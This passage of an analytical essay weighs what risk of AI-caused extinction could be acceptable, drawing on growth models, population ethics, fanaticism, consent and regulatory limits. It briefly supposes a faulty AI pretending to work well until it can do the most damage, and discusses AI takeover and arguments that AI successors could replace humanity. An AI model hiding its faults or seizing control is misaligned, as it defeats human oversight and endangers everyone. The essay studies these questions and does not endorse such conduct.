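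Houlden (2024) extends the simpler model in Jones's *'The AI Dilemma'* by adding growth without AI and safety progress. Jones assumed that growth stops when the planner shuts the AI down. If the economy instead grows by 2 per cent a year without AI, a planner with nearly logarithmic utility should run the AI for 15 years rather than 37, which cuts the total risk from about 31 to 14 per cent.

Houlden then considers a six-month pause before the launch of an AI that brings growth of 30 per cent and a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent. Houlden assumes that the pause lowers that yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth, but stresses that it is unlikely to do so without investment in safety research. The pause is worthwhile only if utility levels off slowly and either the planner is patient or the pause achieves the larger reduction. At best it raises the value of the future by 3.27 per cent,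 while the losses in other cases are around 0.4 per cent. (Houlden also looked for the best length of pause, but later found an error in the code behind those results.)

A pause could also reveal how dangerous AI is. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have shown that society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and its developers don't bear all of them.

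### Whether everyday choices can settle the question

Economists estimate γ from individual behaviour, such as how much people work and save. Growiec and Prettner rely on estimates that are mostly above 1, but concede that applying them to human extinction is "uncharted territory". Someone's willingness to save for retirement may be a poor guide to whether they would gamble with everyone's survival. Raising γ from 1 to 1.5 changes the acceptable risk by a factor of nearly four on Jones's scale and 160 on Growiec and Prettner's, so an error in γ could matter more than any disagreement about AI itself.

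Like Bostrom's, these models treat a 1% chance that everyone dies, for example, as no worse than the certain death of 1% of people. Jones notes that many people find extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower the cut-offs. Growiec and Prettner point out that the decision may fall to a few political leaders and chief executives with an unusually high tolerance for existential risk, and Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse. If they are right, some company founders may accept a large risk without being more hopeful about AI, or gloomier about the alternative, than other people, though neither paper tests this.

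The assumption of a fixed ceiling on utility may also be wrong. Houlden cites Philip Trammell's objection that new products make money more useful. For example, an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine. AI might therefore raise the ceiling instead of only moving people closer to it. If it immediately doubled the ceiling, Jones's cut-off for growth of 10 per cent with γ at 2 would rise from 4.9 to 53 per cent. Nobody can estimate such a change from what people buy today. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* argues more broadly that a goal stated only as consumption, utility or survival leaves open much of what would make life after advanced AI good.

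## Whether the long-run future would be good, and whether it must be human

Most of the calculations so far give extinction a value of 0 and survival a positive value. This assumes that a surviving civilisation would do more good than harm, and that nothing worthwhile would remain if AI killed everyone. Some philosophers doubt that the future would be good, and some supporters of faster AI progress think machines could carry on a valuable civilisation without humans. Doubting either assumption can greatly change the acceptable risk.

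### Whether survival is good

The Sentience Institute points out that prioritizing extinction risk makes sense only if human survival and expansion into space have a highly positive expected value. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, adds that anyone who tries to secure a long and happy future also raises the chance of a long and miserable one, because they may make it long without making it happy. Tomasik (2013), in *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*, has mixed feelings about preventing extinction because he worries about the consequences of space settlement.

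Brauner and Grosse-Holz defend the usual assumption in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They add up the welfare of all sentient beings and argue that nearly everything at stake lies in futures where humanity's descendants settle space, because those futures contain the most beings.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin by imagining today's world on a larger scale. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals probably do not have lives worth living. Wild animals vastly outnumber both, and many small species produce huge numbers of young that soon die painfully. The total therefore depends on how much a small animal's welfare counts. In their model, the future is good on average if welfare counts in proportion to an animal's number of neurons, and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth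 as many neurons as a human counts for a ten-thousandth of a human under the first rule and a hundredth under the second. They have little confidence in the model's other assumptions either.

Their main argument is about what future people will want. Humanity's descendants might share the values we would hold after careful thought, care about things that leave us indifferent, or want exactly what we would hate. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the last is very unlikely, because few of the countless possible aims are the exact opposite of ours. If so, what powerful descendants do on purpose should be good on average.

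Future people might cause great harm by accident. Factory farming hurts animals, though nobody invented it for that purpose. A civilisation could likewise create enormous numbers of sentient digital workers and make them miserable by ignoring their welfare. Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that even a little concern for such beings would help them a lot. They conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most views that count welfare, though not on those that strongly prioritise preventing suffering. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues reply that preventing extinction could still have negative expected value.

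Allowing for uncertainty about ethics, MacAskill personally estimates that suffering deserves roughly 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness, so a future would need 4 to 10 times as much happiness as suffering to be good overall. He still suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than preventing futures full of suffering, partly because he expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad things.

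Brauner and Grosse-Holz see little value in leaving the decision to later and wiser generations, who could refuse to settle space if it would do harm. They think people good enough to refuse would probably have settled space fairly well anyway, while the worst futures would be controlled by rulers or machines that would never consider whether to refuse. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* concludes that people should put some effort into preventing the worst outcomes now, and explicitly does not recommend making extinction more likely.

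### Good futures that fall far short

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, thinks that even if humanity survives, the future will probably be far less good than it could be. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, estimates the value of the future as a product:

S × F,

where S is the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century and F is the expected value of the future if it does, as a share of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. MacAskill puts S above 80 per cent and F below 10 per cent.

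Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) compares two ways of improving the long-run future: making survival more likely, and making the future better if we survive. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent, and surviving futures are on average worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one, the expected value of the future is 8 per cent of the best feasible. Removing all the risk of catastrophe would raise that to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points. Raising the average value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all the risk.

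An extra percentage point of F is worth more than an extra point of S when S is larger than F. The same condition applies to closing an equal fraction of the gap between each and 100 per cent, because S(1 − F) is larger than F(1 − S) exactly when S is larger than F. Someone who gives humanity a 30 per cent chance of survival, but expects survivors to achieve 60 per cent of what is possible, should therefore put survival first. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are very worried about AI but otherwise very hopeful, seem to be in this position.

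The comparison assumes that both kinds of progress are equally hard, which MacAskill thinks is the weakest part of his case. A single company can pay for research that makes an AI takeover less likely, but deciding who may settle other star systems, or what rights digital minds should have, would probably require international agreement.

MacAskill's low figure for F also depends on how value grows with resources. He describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people who live without war or environmental damage, and suggests that it might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that is possible. If value has a fairly low ceiling, such a world is already close to the best possible, so F is high and survival matters most again. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) admits that common sense supports such a ceiling, but argues that nobody should be certain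 enough of it to focus only on survival.

Another reason to expect a high F is that very rich people eventually run out of selfish uses for their money. If they care even slightly about doing good, they might spend nearly all the rest on it. But some desires have no natural limit. People could want to collect galaxies, or fill them with temples to a god who doesn't exist. A dictator might also avoid learning what is good in order to keep their current aims.

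Improving the future can even conflict with securing it. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a world government that would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently make the future 5 per cent less valuable by reducing freedom and diversity. The future's expected value would be lower with the world government (95 per cent of the original) than without it (99 per cent), but someone who cared only about preventing catastrophe would still choose it.

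Another reason to discount a future that humanity only narrowly secures is that catastrophe may be more likely when the world is badly run. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and, if it survives, a future worth 19 per cent of the best possible. The badly run world has a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 1 per cent. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that they live in the badly run world. The future they save is therefore worth 1.9 per cent of the best on average, rather than the 10 per cent expected if both worlds were equally likely. The size of the effect depends on how closely the risk of catastrophe is linked to bad government, which nobody has measured.

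None of this changes the acceptable risk from AI if F is equally low with and without AI. If extinction is worth 0, the acceptable risk is 20 per cent whether the future is worth 100 with AI and 80 without, or 10 with AI and 8 without.

Suppose that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a delay, and that the future is worth 10 per cent of the best possible future whether AI comes now or later. The acceptable risk of going ahead now is then 10 per cent. If the delay gives people time to build better institutions and raises the future's value to 12.5 per cent, waiting is worth 11.25 per cent. That is more than the 10 per cent they would get from perfectly safe AI now, so they should wait. If early AI instead helps people think more clearly about ethics and raises the value to 12.5 per cent, while delay leaves it at 10, the acceptable risk is 28 per cent. Forethought suggests both delaying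 AI to allow more deliberation and using AI to improve moral reflection, so its essays don't settle which effect is larger.

### The Existential Choices debate

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held Existential Choices Debate Week. Users rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed that an extra person or donation would do more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive".

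The organisers defined "our" to include all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Under this definition, an AI that killed every human and then built its own civilisation would not have caused extinction. In the debate's *Discussion Thread*, one voter complained that the definition completely changed the question and decided to ignore the definition. The organisers then proposed counting such a world as extinct if the AI was not conscious or had no moral value. Another participant objected that people who disagreed about ethics would then disagree about what counted as extinction.

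Because voters were answering different questions, their reasons are more informative than the tally. Several who favoured preventing extinction thought that improving the future might matter more but had little idea how to do it. One added that a future that seemed unobjectionable to people a century ago would probably seem bad today, which is a reason to secure humanity's survival without trying to shape what follows. Some voters on the other side thought that only suffering matters, or that people already have plenty of selfish reasons to prevent extinction. One participant saw work on AI risk as almost entirely a way to improve the future, because intelligent life would probably continue even if all humans died.

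Forum user jackva thought the question had little practical use, since few projects predictably affect only survival or only the quality of what follows. This seems true of much AI safety work. An AI that reliably cares about sentient beings is less likely to kill everyone and more likely to create a good world.

The Forum returned to the subject a year later, when Tremlett (2026) announced in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* that the next debate would be on whether a world in which AI goes well for humans would by default go well for other sentient beings too. The topic had come third in a users' vote. Someone who thinks such a world would not go well for other sentient beings should put a lower value on success. If harm to animals and digital minds reduces G from 100 to 85, while the future without AI stays at 80, the acceptable risk falls from 20 per cent to 6 per cent.

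### Whether AI could carry on a valuable civilisation

Matthew Barnett argues that utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible whoever enjoys it, have no simple reason to delay AI. An asteroid that destroyed all life on Earth would leave no civilisation here, but an AI that killed or overthrew humanity could go on to settle the galaxy and fill it with beings whose lives were worth living. The usual argument from humanity's vast future shows that having a civilisation matters more than when it begins, but not that the civilisation has to be human.

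Barnett accepts that utilitarians could fill this gap by arguing that AIs would lack conscious experience, suffer, or care less than humans about the welfare of others. He complains that supporters of delay rarely offer evidence for any of these claims, and suspects that many simply want the human species to survive. He compares an AI takeover to each generation dying and leaving the world to the next. The comparison has an important weakness, because the next generation does not usually kill the previous one.

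Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) partly agrees, arguing that anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad in the long run has to believe that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, not only that some civilisation is better than none. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow that AI systems could bring about a near-best future if they came to hold the right moral views and wanted to act on them.

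The table shows how the value of an AI civilisation affects the acceptable risk. It assumes that successful AI is worth 100 and the future without AI is worth 80.

| What follows if AI kills or overthrows humanity | Value (B) | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing of value | 0 | 20% |
| An even chance of mindless machines or a civilisation worth 50 | 25 | 27% |
| A civilisation half as good as success | 50 | 40% |
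| A civilisation as good as the future without AI | 80 | Any risk short of certainty |

Even an unimpressive AI civilisation could greatly change how much risk is acceptable. If humans would achieve only 10 per cent of what is possible, AIs that achieved 5 per cent would do half as well, and the acceptable risk would be double what it would be if they achieved nothing. Pessimism about human civilisation therefore makes replacement by AI look like a smaller loss.

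The most obvious difficulty is that AIs might not have experiences. If they had none, they could cover the galaxy with machinery and nobody would be there to enjoy it. Barnett replies that many effective altruists can't easily assume advanced AIs would be unconscious, because they accept functionalism, the theory that consciousness depends on what a system computes and not on what it is made of. But functionalism doesn't imply that every intelligent system is conscious, and conscious AIs might be miserable.

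A commenter on Barnett's essay argued that AIs would probably not care about what humans care about, so a universe they controlled would be worse by human standards. Barnett asked whose standards these were, since people disagree, and suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the preference sounds. He thinks we should suspend judgement, because we know so little about an AI civilisation that it could as easily be much better than ours as much worse.

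Despite this ignorance, we have reason to think the human civilisation is more promising. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that what we would value after reflection probably depends on human culture and the structure of human brains, so humanity's descendants are more likely to share those values than an AI with arbitrary ones. If only a narrow range of futures would be good, as MacAskill believes, an AI that isn't aiming for one of them will probably not bring one about. This argument is strongest against an AI with goals unrelated to ours and weaker against one that has absorbed many human values but will not obey people.

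Other successors are possible if something besides AI wipes humanity out. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth if most other mammals survived, and gives about an even chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe. He estimates that if these civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction is perhaps 75 per cent less valuable than it seems.

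The possibility that something of value would replace humanity makes the outlook without AI less bleak for someone with an impersonal view. Suppose they value the future without AI at 80 out of 100 because they see a 20 per cent chance of extinction from a pandemic. If replacements would on average recover 75 per cent of the loss, that future is worth 95. An AI that took over the Earth and spread through space might prevent any replacement. If it did, and created nothing of value itself, the acceptable risk from AI would fall from 20 per cent to 5 per cent.

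### Three views of extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process of dying out, from being extinct, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that a process involving mass death would be terrible. Torres sorts philosophers into three groups by what they think of being extinct.

The equivalence view holds that extinction is exactly as bad as the process that causes it, so the end of humanity would not be bad if everyone freely chose not to have children. If an AI killed everyone, that would be the worst mass killing possible, but the absence of later generations would not make it worse. Torres holds roughly this position, and notes that people who knew they were the last generation might suffer a despair that smaller disasters do not cause.

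Equivalence views can support very different levels of acceptable risk. Someone who adds up benefits and harms to living people may accept a high risk if AI would greatly lengthen their lives. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns assesses extinction using contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. On her account, causing extinction need not be wrong if it does not harm present people against their will. Killing them would wrong them however happy their successors were, so a flourishing AI civilisation could not raise the acceptable risk. This doesn't set an exact limit, because contractualists still have to explain which risks people could reasonably reject. Societies allow driving, for example, although it sometimes kills bystanders.

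On a further-loss view, the absence of humanity would be bad in addition to the deaths, often because it would prevent an enormous number of good lives. How much risk someone with this view should accept depends on what they think would be lost. AI successors might make up for the loss of happy lives, but not for the loss of humanity itself. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* discusses the proposal that humanity has "final" value, meaning it matters for its own sake and not only because future people would enjoy their lives. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last, and that singing, jokes and family celebrations would all disappear with humanity.

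Barnett would call a preference for human continuity speciesist. But people can want their own language to survive without thinking that speakers of other languages matter less. The harder problem, for anyone who also cares about the welfare of AIs, is deciding how many happy artificial lives would make up for the loss of humanity.

Different definitions can hide this disagreement. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could include a superintelligence. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill include non-biological descendants if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. So two people who want to prevent "human extinction" may disagree about whether to prevent the replacement of every living person.

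Pro-extinctionists believe it would be better for humanity to be extinct than to continue existing, usually because life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to nature. Most of them reject killing, so their view doesn't make every risk from AI acceptable. David Benatar, for example, thinks humanity should die out only by people choosing not to have children. An AI catastrophe would violate that condition, and it might not leave the universe empty.

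### How pessimism can raise the cost of failure

Someone who expects suffering to outweigh happiness might value the future at −10 with or without AI. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone and leave an empty universe worth 0, going ahead is worth −10(1 − p), where p is the probability of catastrophe. This value rises with p, so a higher risk makes going ahead more attractive to this person. In the Forum debate, a voter who thought the far future would be bad on average was asked why they didn't try to increase extinction risk. Another participant replied that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing.

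The conclusion changes if civilisation needs AI to spread. Suppose someone values the future without AI at −1, because humanity stays on one planet, and success with AI at −10, because it leads to the settlement of space. This person should refuse even perfectly safe AI. If they decided purely by expected value and the catastrophe left nothing behind, giving it a value of 0, they would want AI only if it were more than 90 per cent likely to kill everyone.

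The conclusion changes again if the AI that kills humanity goes on to settle space and creates vast numbers of suffering minds. If that outcome is worth −100, and the future is worth −10 either with successful AI or without AI, any risk of catastrophe makes going ahead worse than refusing. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly conclude that strongly suffering-focused views give little reason to prevent extinction in general, but probably give a reason to prevent extinction by misaligned AI.

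Optimists should worry about this possibility too. If success is worth 100, the future without AI is worth 80, and a catastrophe leaves a civilisation worth 50, the acceptable risk of catastrophe is 40 per cent. If a tenth of catastrophes instead lead to a future worth −1,000, the average value of a catastrophe falls to −55 and the acceptable risk falls to 13 per cent.

Such a future could also come about under human control. MacAskill describes how a world government could tell an AI to enforce a constitution forever, store copies of the AI in many places, and use the original to check that later versions had not changed their goals. A ruler could live on as a digital copy and design citizens who would never want to rebel. If the constitution permitted cruelty to digital minds, the AI could do what its makers wanted and still bring about one of the worst outcomes. A person who fears this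 should lower their estimate of G as well as B, and making AI more obedient would not fully reassure them.

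## Whether expected value should settle the matter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is one of the few people who have stated how much risk they would accept. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), written while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

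His main reason is curiosity. For a million years only humans could hold an intelligent conversation, and now something else can. He expects that an AI clever enough to be terrifying could also prove theorems that people can't, and might explain quantum gravity or consciousness. He also distrusts confident opposition to new technology. He thinks the campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, who felt sure they were saving the world, made it more dependent on fossil fuels.

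In the threshold formula, an acceptable risk of 2 per cent means the future without the answers is worth 98 per cent of the future with them. Aaronson therefore values the answers at about a fiftieth of the rest of humanity's future. The bargain doesn't include longer lives or greater wealth, so he might accept a larger risk for AI as a whole.

Some readers mistook Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2 per cent for his estimate of the risk. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), he pointed out that he had never given an estimate, and then put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 per cent as well. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". Even before AI, he had considered a catastrophe this century much more likely than 2 per cent, because of nuclear war, climate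 change and ecological collapse. He is pessimistic about humanity and wants AI built, but he attributes his Faust parameter to curiosity rather than pessimism.

### Staking everything on a good bet

Scott Alexander, who is also gloomy about a future without AI, replied to Aaronson in *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023). He agrees about nuclear power but thinks AI is different because a faulty AI might pretend to work well until it could do the most damage. His main argument uses the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake on a favourable bet.

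Suppose a gambler with $1,000 can bet any amount each day on a coin flip at even money, and guesses correctly 75 per cent of the time. Every dollar staked returns $1.50 on average, so staking everything seems best. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of their wealth, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. The Kelly rule is to choose the fraction that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, by maximising

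0.75 × ln(1 + f) + 0.25 × ln(1 − f).

The answer is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which is a half. The table compares four strategies.

| Share of wealth staked each time | Average wealth after ten rounds | Median wealth after ten rounds | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | $1,629 | $1,736 | None |
| Half | $9,313 | $6,407 | None |
| Nine-tenths | $41,085 | $1,698 | None |
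| Everything | $57,665 | $0 | 94% |

Staking everything on every flip gives the highest average payoff, but only because of a 6 per cent chance of winning all ten and ending up with $1,024,000.

Alexander concludes that people should bet heavily on science and technology but never stake everything at once. If humanity tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, a handful of people die in accidents and everyone else lives in abundance. If it tries ten like AI with the same odds, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. The even odds are only an illustration, and in another March 2023 essay he put the risk from AI at about 33 per cent.

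The Kelly rule is really a form of expected-value reasoning. A gambler who follows it maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, which economists call logarithmic utility. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the gambler must refuse even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything. Alexander doesn't go that far. He notes that the first vaccination had some minute chance of creating a germ that killed everyone, and he doesn't think it was a mistake. Jones also used logarithmic utility in his growth model, but he gave death a finite value and found that an extinction risk of about a third could be acceptable. Deciding which of them is right requires a judgement about how bad extinction is, which the Kelly rule doesn't provide.

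The rule also works best for a long series of bets, in which a ruined gambler misses all the later rounds. If humanity builds superintelligence once and the danger then ends, there is no such series, and the threshold formula already counts the future humanity would lose. But if every new generation of AI is a fresh gamble, someone who accepted a 2 per cent risk each time would face a total risk of 18 per cent after ten generations and about 50 per cent after 34. They would need to decide how much risk to accept for the whole series.

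Developers could try to follow Alexander's advice by treating AI development as a series of small bets, testing each system before building a stronger one. This works while failures are survivable, as when a chatbot insults its users, but not once a system could take over. If faulty systems can hide their faults, earlier successes are also weak evidence that the next system is safe.

The casino comparison is most misleading about not playing. A gambler who walks away keeps their money, but humanity would still face every other danger if it refused to build AI. Alexander himself calls it "pretty depressing" to imagine that nobody ever tries to create AI and humanity dies of something else a century or two later. A rule against any chance of ruin would therefore forbid both building AI and refusing to build it. The rule is sensible only if it means keeping the total chance of ruin as low as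 possible, which is the aim of Binder's timing model.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Expected value can also favour giving up a great deal for a tiny chance of something enormous. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, imagines a donor with $2,000. One charity would certainly use the money to prevent a death from malaria. The other does speculative research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism. It holds that a gamble with any chance of success above zero is better than any certain benefit, provided the prize is large enough.

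Most people find it absurd to give up a near-certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one, but this conclusion is hard to avoid. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 99.8 per cent, and so on. Each exchange looks like a bargain, because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a thousandth of its value. But after 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day.

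Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must do one of three unattractive things. It can be reckless and approve of the final ticket. It can be timid and reject some exchange along the way, even though that exchange offers vastly more for almost no extra risk. Or it can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

The most natural defence of timidity is that value has a ceiling. If a million years of happy life is almost as good as a life can be, more years aren't worth any extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas find a ceiling less plausible when the benefit is more people with good lives. If there is a limit to how good the whole history of the world can be, the value of creating more good lives also depends on how close history already is to that limit. Someone deciding whether to take a gamble might need to find out how well the ancient Egyptians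 lived. Wilkinson thinks such implications are harder to accept than fanaticism, and he has since defended a version of the Egyptian argument against two critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

Other philosophers would ignore probabilities below some cut-off. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. He also answers Bradley Monton, who argues that people live only once and will almost certainly never see a long shot succeed. Wilkinson says that the choices of countless people affect how well the world goes, so some of their long shots will succeed. This reply is less convincing for gambles that risk extinction, because humanity has only one future and a loss would end everyone's chances at once.

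Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that the standard objections to rejecting fanaticism either refute only some ways of rejecting it or cause trouble for fanatics too. Barrett compares theories of choice to classical mechanics, which works for ordinary objects but fails at extreme speeds. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reaches a similar conclusion in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He argues that people can set decision theory aside when it gives bad results, just as they did without it for most of history.

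A 2 per cent risk of extinction is far from tiny, so rejecting fanaticism is no reason to ignore it. Rejecting fanaticism does, however, weaken the most extreme arguments for caution. Bostrom's lower estimate of how many people the nearby galaxies could support implies about 10³⁰ lives over a billion years. If a year's delay reduced existential risk by one in a trillion, it would save 10¹⁸ lives on average. That is far more than the 62 million people who die each year, so by expected value the delay would be worthwhile even if AI could have saved all of them. Someone who rejects fanaticism can oppose that delay, but cannot use the same reason to dismiss one that would lower the risk by a whole percentage point.

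Expected value can also justify almost any risk of extinction if the possible benefits of AI are unbounded. If the choice is now or never, a good enough future justifies a risk of 99.9999 per cent, which means giving up a good future for a one-in-a-million chance of a better one. A ceiling on value prevents this. If extinction is worth 0 and the best possible future is worth k times the future without AI, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 1/k. That is 50 per cent if AI could at most double the future's value, and 90 per cent if AI could make it at most ten times as good. Anyone who uses such a ceiling to reject promises about AI should also apply it to the astronomical numbers used to argue for caution.

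Infinite benefits don't help the case for hurrying either. If waiting also keeps some chance of an infinitely good future, both choices have infinite expected value, so expected value can't rank them. The obvious tie-breaker is which choice gives the better chance of reaching that future, and that could well be waiting.

A rule of ignoring small probabilities can give different answers for an individual and for the group they belong to. One safety researcher may have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, while the whole field has a substantial chance. If each researcher ignored their own tiny chance, nobody would do the work.

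### Risking other people's lives

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Part of the complaint is that the lives belong to other people. A 2 per cent risk to eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and many of the eight billion would not accept any risk of death in exchange for a theory of quantum gravity.

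Yudkowsky and Soares make consent central to their view of most technologies. In *Are you anti-technology?*, they write that if an invention endangers only customers who understand the risks, the choice is theirs. But they don't always require consent. They approve of London's industrialisation because it raised living standards for everyone, even though burning coal gave many bystanders lung cancer. Their objection to superintelligence must therefore depend on how much harm it could do, as well as on who agreed to it.

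In response to the question of who gave AI companies the right to release their products, Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, cars or the internet. He also asks what right anyone has to take generative AI away now that people have seen it. His examples show that society has adopted new technologies without everyone's consent. But a printing press could not kill everyone, so the examples don't show that society should waive consent for a technology that might.

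A stronger reply is that delay would also lead to deaths if AI could cure ageing, and the people who die waiting may not have agreed to the pause. Alexander, though wary of AI, thinks something similar has already happened in medicine. He believes ethics boards set up to protect research subjects have prevented a handful of deaths and caused hundreds of thousands by delaying treatments.

Many people consider it worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. On that view, a company whose AI wiped out humanity would do something worse than a government whose caution let people die of old age. The distinction favours caution, but not decisively. A government that bans AI does more than fail to save people, because it stops willing researchers from developing a cure and willing patients from using it.

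Everyone cannot have a veto either, because some people would veto building AI and others would veto delaying it, leaving no permissible choice. Any workable form of consent has to bind some people who disagree. Häggström's proposal would do this by requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

A decision based on consent also has to take account of how many people refuse a risk, so a survey of acceptable risk would need to report that number. Suppose six people in ten would accept a risk of up to 10 per cent, and the other four would accept none. The average acceptable risk is 6 per cent. Judged by that average, a risk of 5 per cent looks tolerable, even though it would expose 40 per cent of people to a danger they had refused.

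### What regulators tolerate

Societies already impose risks on people who haven't individually agreed to them. Regulators cap some of those risks at levels far below the figures that people discuss for AI.

US Federal Aviation Administration guidance limits the probability of any single failure that would probably destroy an airliner to about one in a billion per flight hour. This limit comes from dividing a target of one such disaster per ten million flight hours among roughly a hundred possible failures. At the overall target, a passenger would need to spend about 23 years in the air to face a 2 per cent risk.

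The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986 under which reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, or about one in two million a year. At that rate, a resident would have to live next to a reactor for about 40,000 years to accumulate a risk of 2 per cent.

Medical regulators set no single limit on acceptable risk, because they weigh each treatment's risks against its benefits. A cancer patient may accept a drug that could kill them, while parents expect a vaccine for healthy babies to be extremely safe. In 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped recommending a rotavirus vaccine that caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in about one in 10,000 infants. Rotavirus killed very few American children but several hundred thousand children a year in poorer countries, where the vaccine could have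 prevented many more deaths than it caused. The right decision for the United States might therefore have been wrong for those countries.

Research on people who cannot consent offers a closer parallel to Aaronson's bargain. Under US federal rules, a study that offers a child no direct benefit may normally expose the child to only slightly more risk than everyday life does, however much scientists would learn. A 2 per cent chance of death would far exceed that limit.

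These comparisons show that the estimated risks from AI are extraordinarily high by the standards of other industries, but they don't prove that the risks are unacceptable. Regulators can set such low limits for aircraft and reactors because both can meet them while still providing most of their benefits, and because people have alternatives to both. Regulators can also check their estimates against crash records and failure tests, whereas nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligence with similar confidence.

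We also can't simply extend regulators' limits to extinction. The UK Health and Safety Executive has proposed treating an industrial accident that kills at least 50 people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an event that killed eight billion people would have to happen less than once in 800 billion years. The risk of nuclear war almost certainly exceeds that limit already, so a world without AI would fail the test too, and the test cannot show which choice is better.

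In February 2023, by contrast, Aaronson suggested that wonder should outweigh fear until AI did at least 0.001 per cent of the harm that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. As far as he knew, ChatGPT had killed nobody. His test is reasonable for a product whose failures harm a few people at a time, but it would give no warning of a catastrophe that came without smaller accidents first. That is why aviation regulators demand evidence of safety before an airliner carries passengers.

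### A limit that is not open to trade

Some people think that certain losses should never be accepted, whatever the benefits. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, appeared to set such a limit on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wrote they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its own future. They called on every leading laboratory to make the same commitment.

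Altman and Brockman's statement rules out more than extinction. A benevolent AI that took control would violate it even if it gave everyone long and happy lives.

It isn't clear how they would treat a mere risk of losing control. Any superintelligence would carry some risk, so a company that refused to accept any could never build one. This refusal would be timid in Beckstead and Thomas' sense, since no benefit, however large, could make up for a tiny increase in risk. If the commitment only rules out knowingly giving up control, the company could accept a risk of 1 per cent, or 20 per cent, and still keep its promise.

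In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They propose that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and relax them as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what AI systems were doing.

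Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where to set the first limit, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. It also doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability of losing control when a laboratory moves on to more powerful systems. Without one, the commitment rules out a bargain that few people would openly propose, and lets Altman and Brockman decide how much risk is acceptable.
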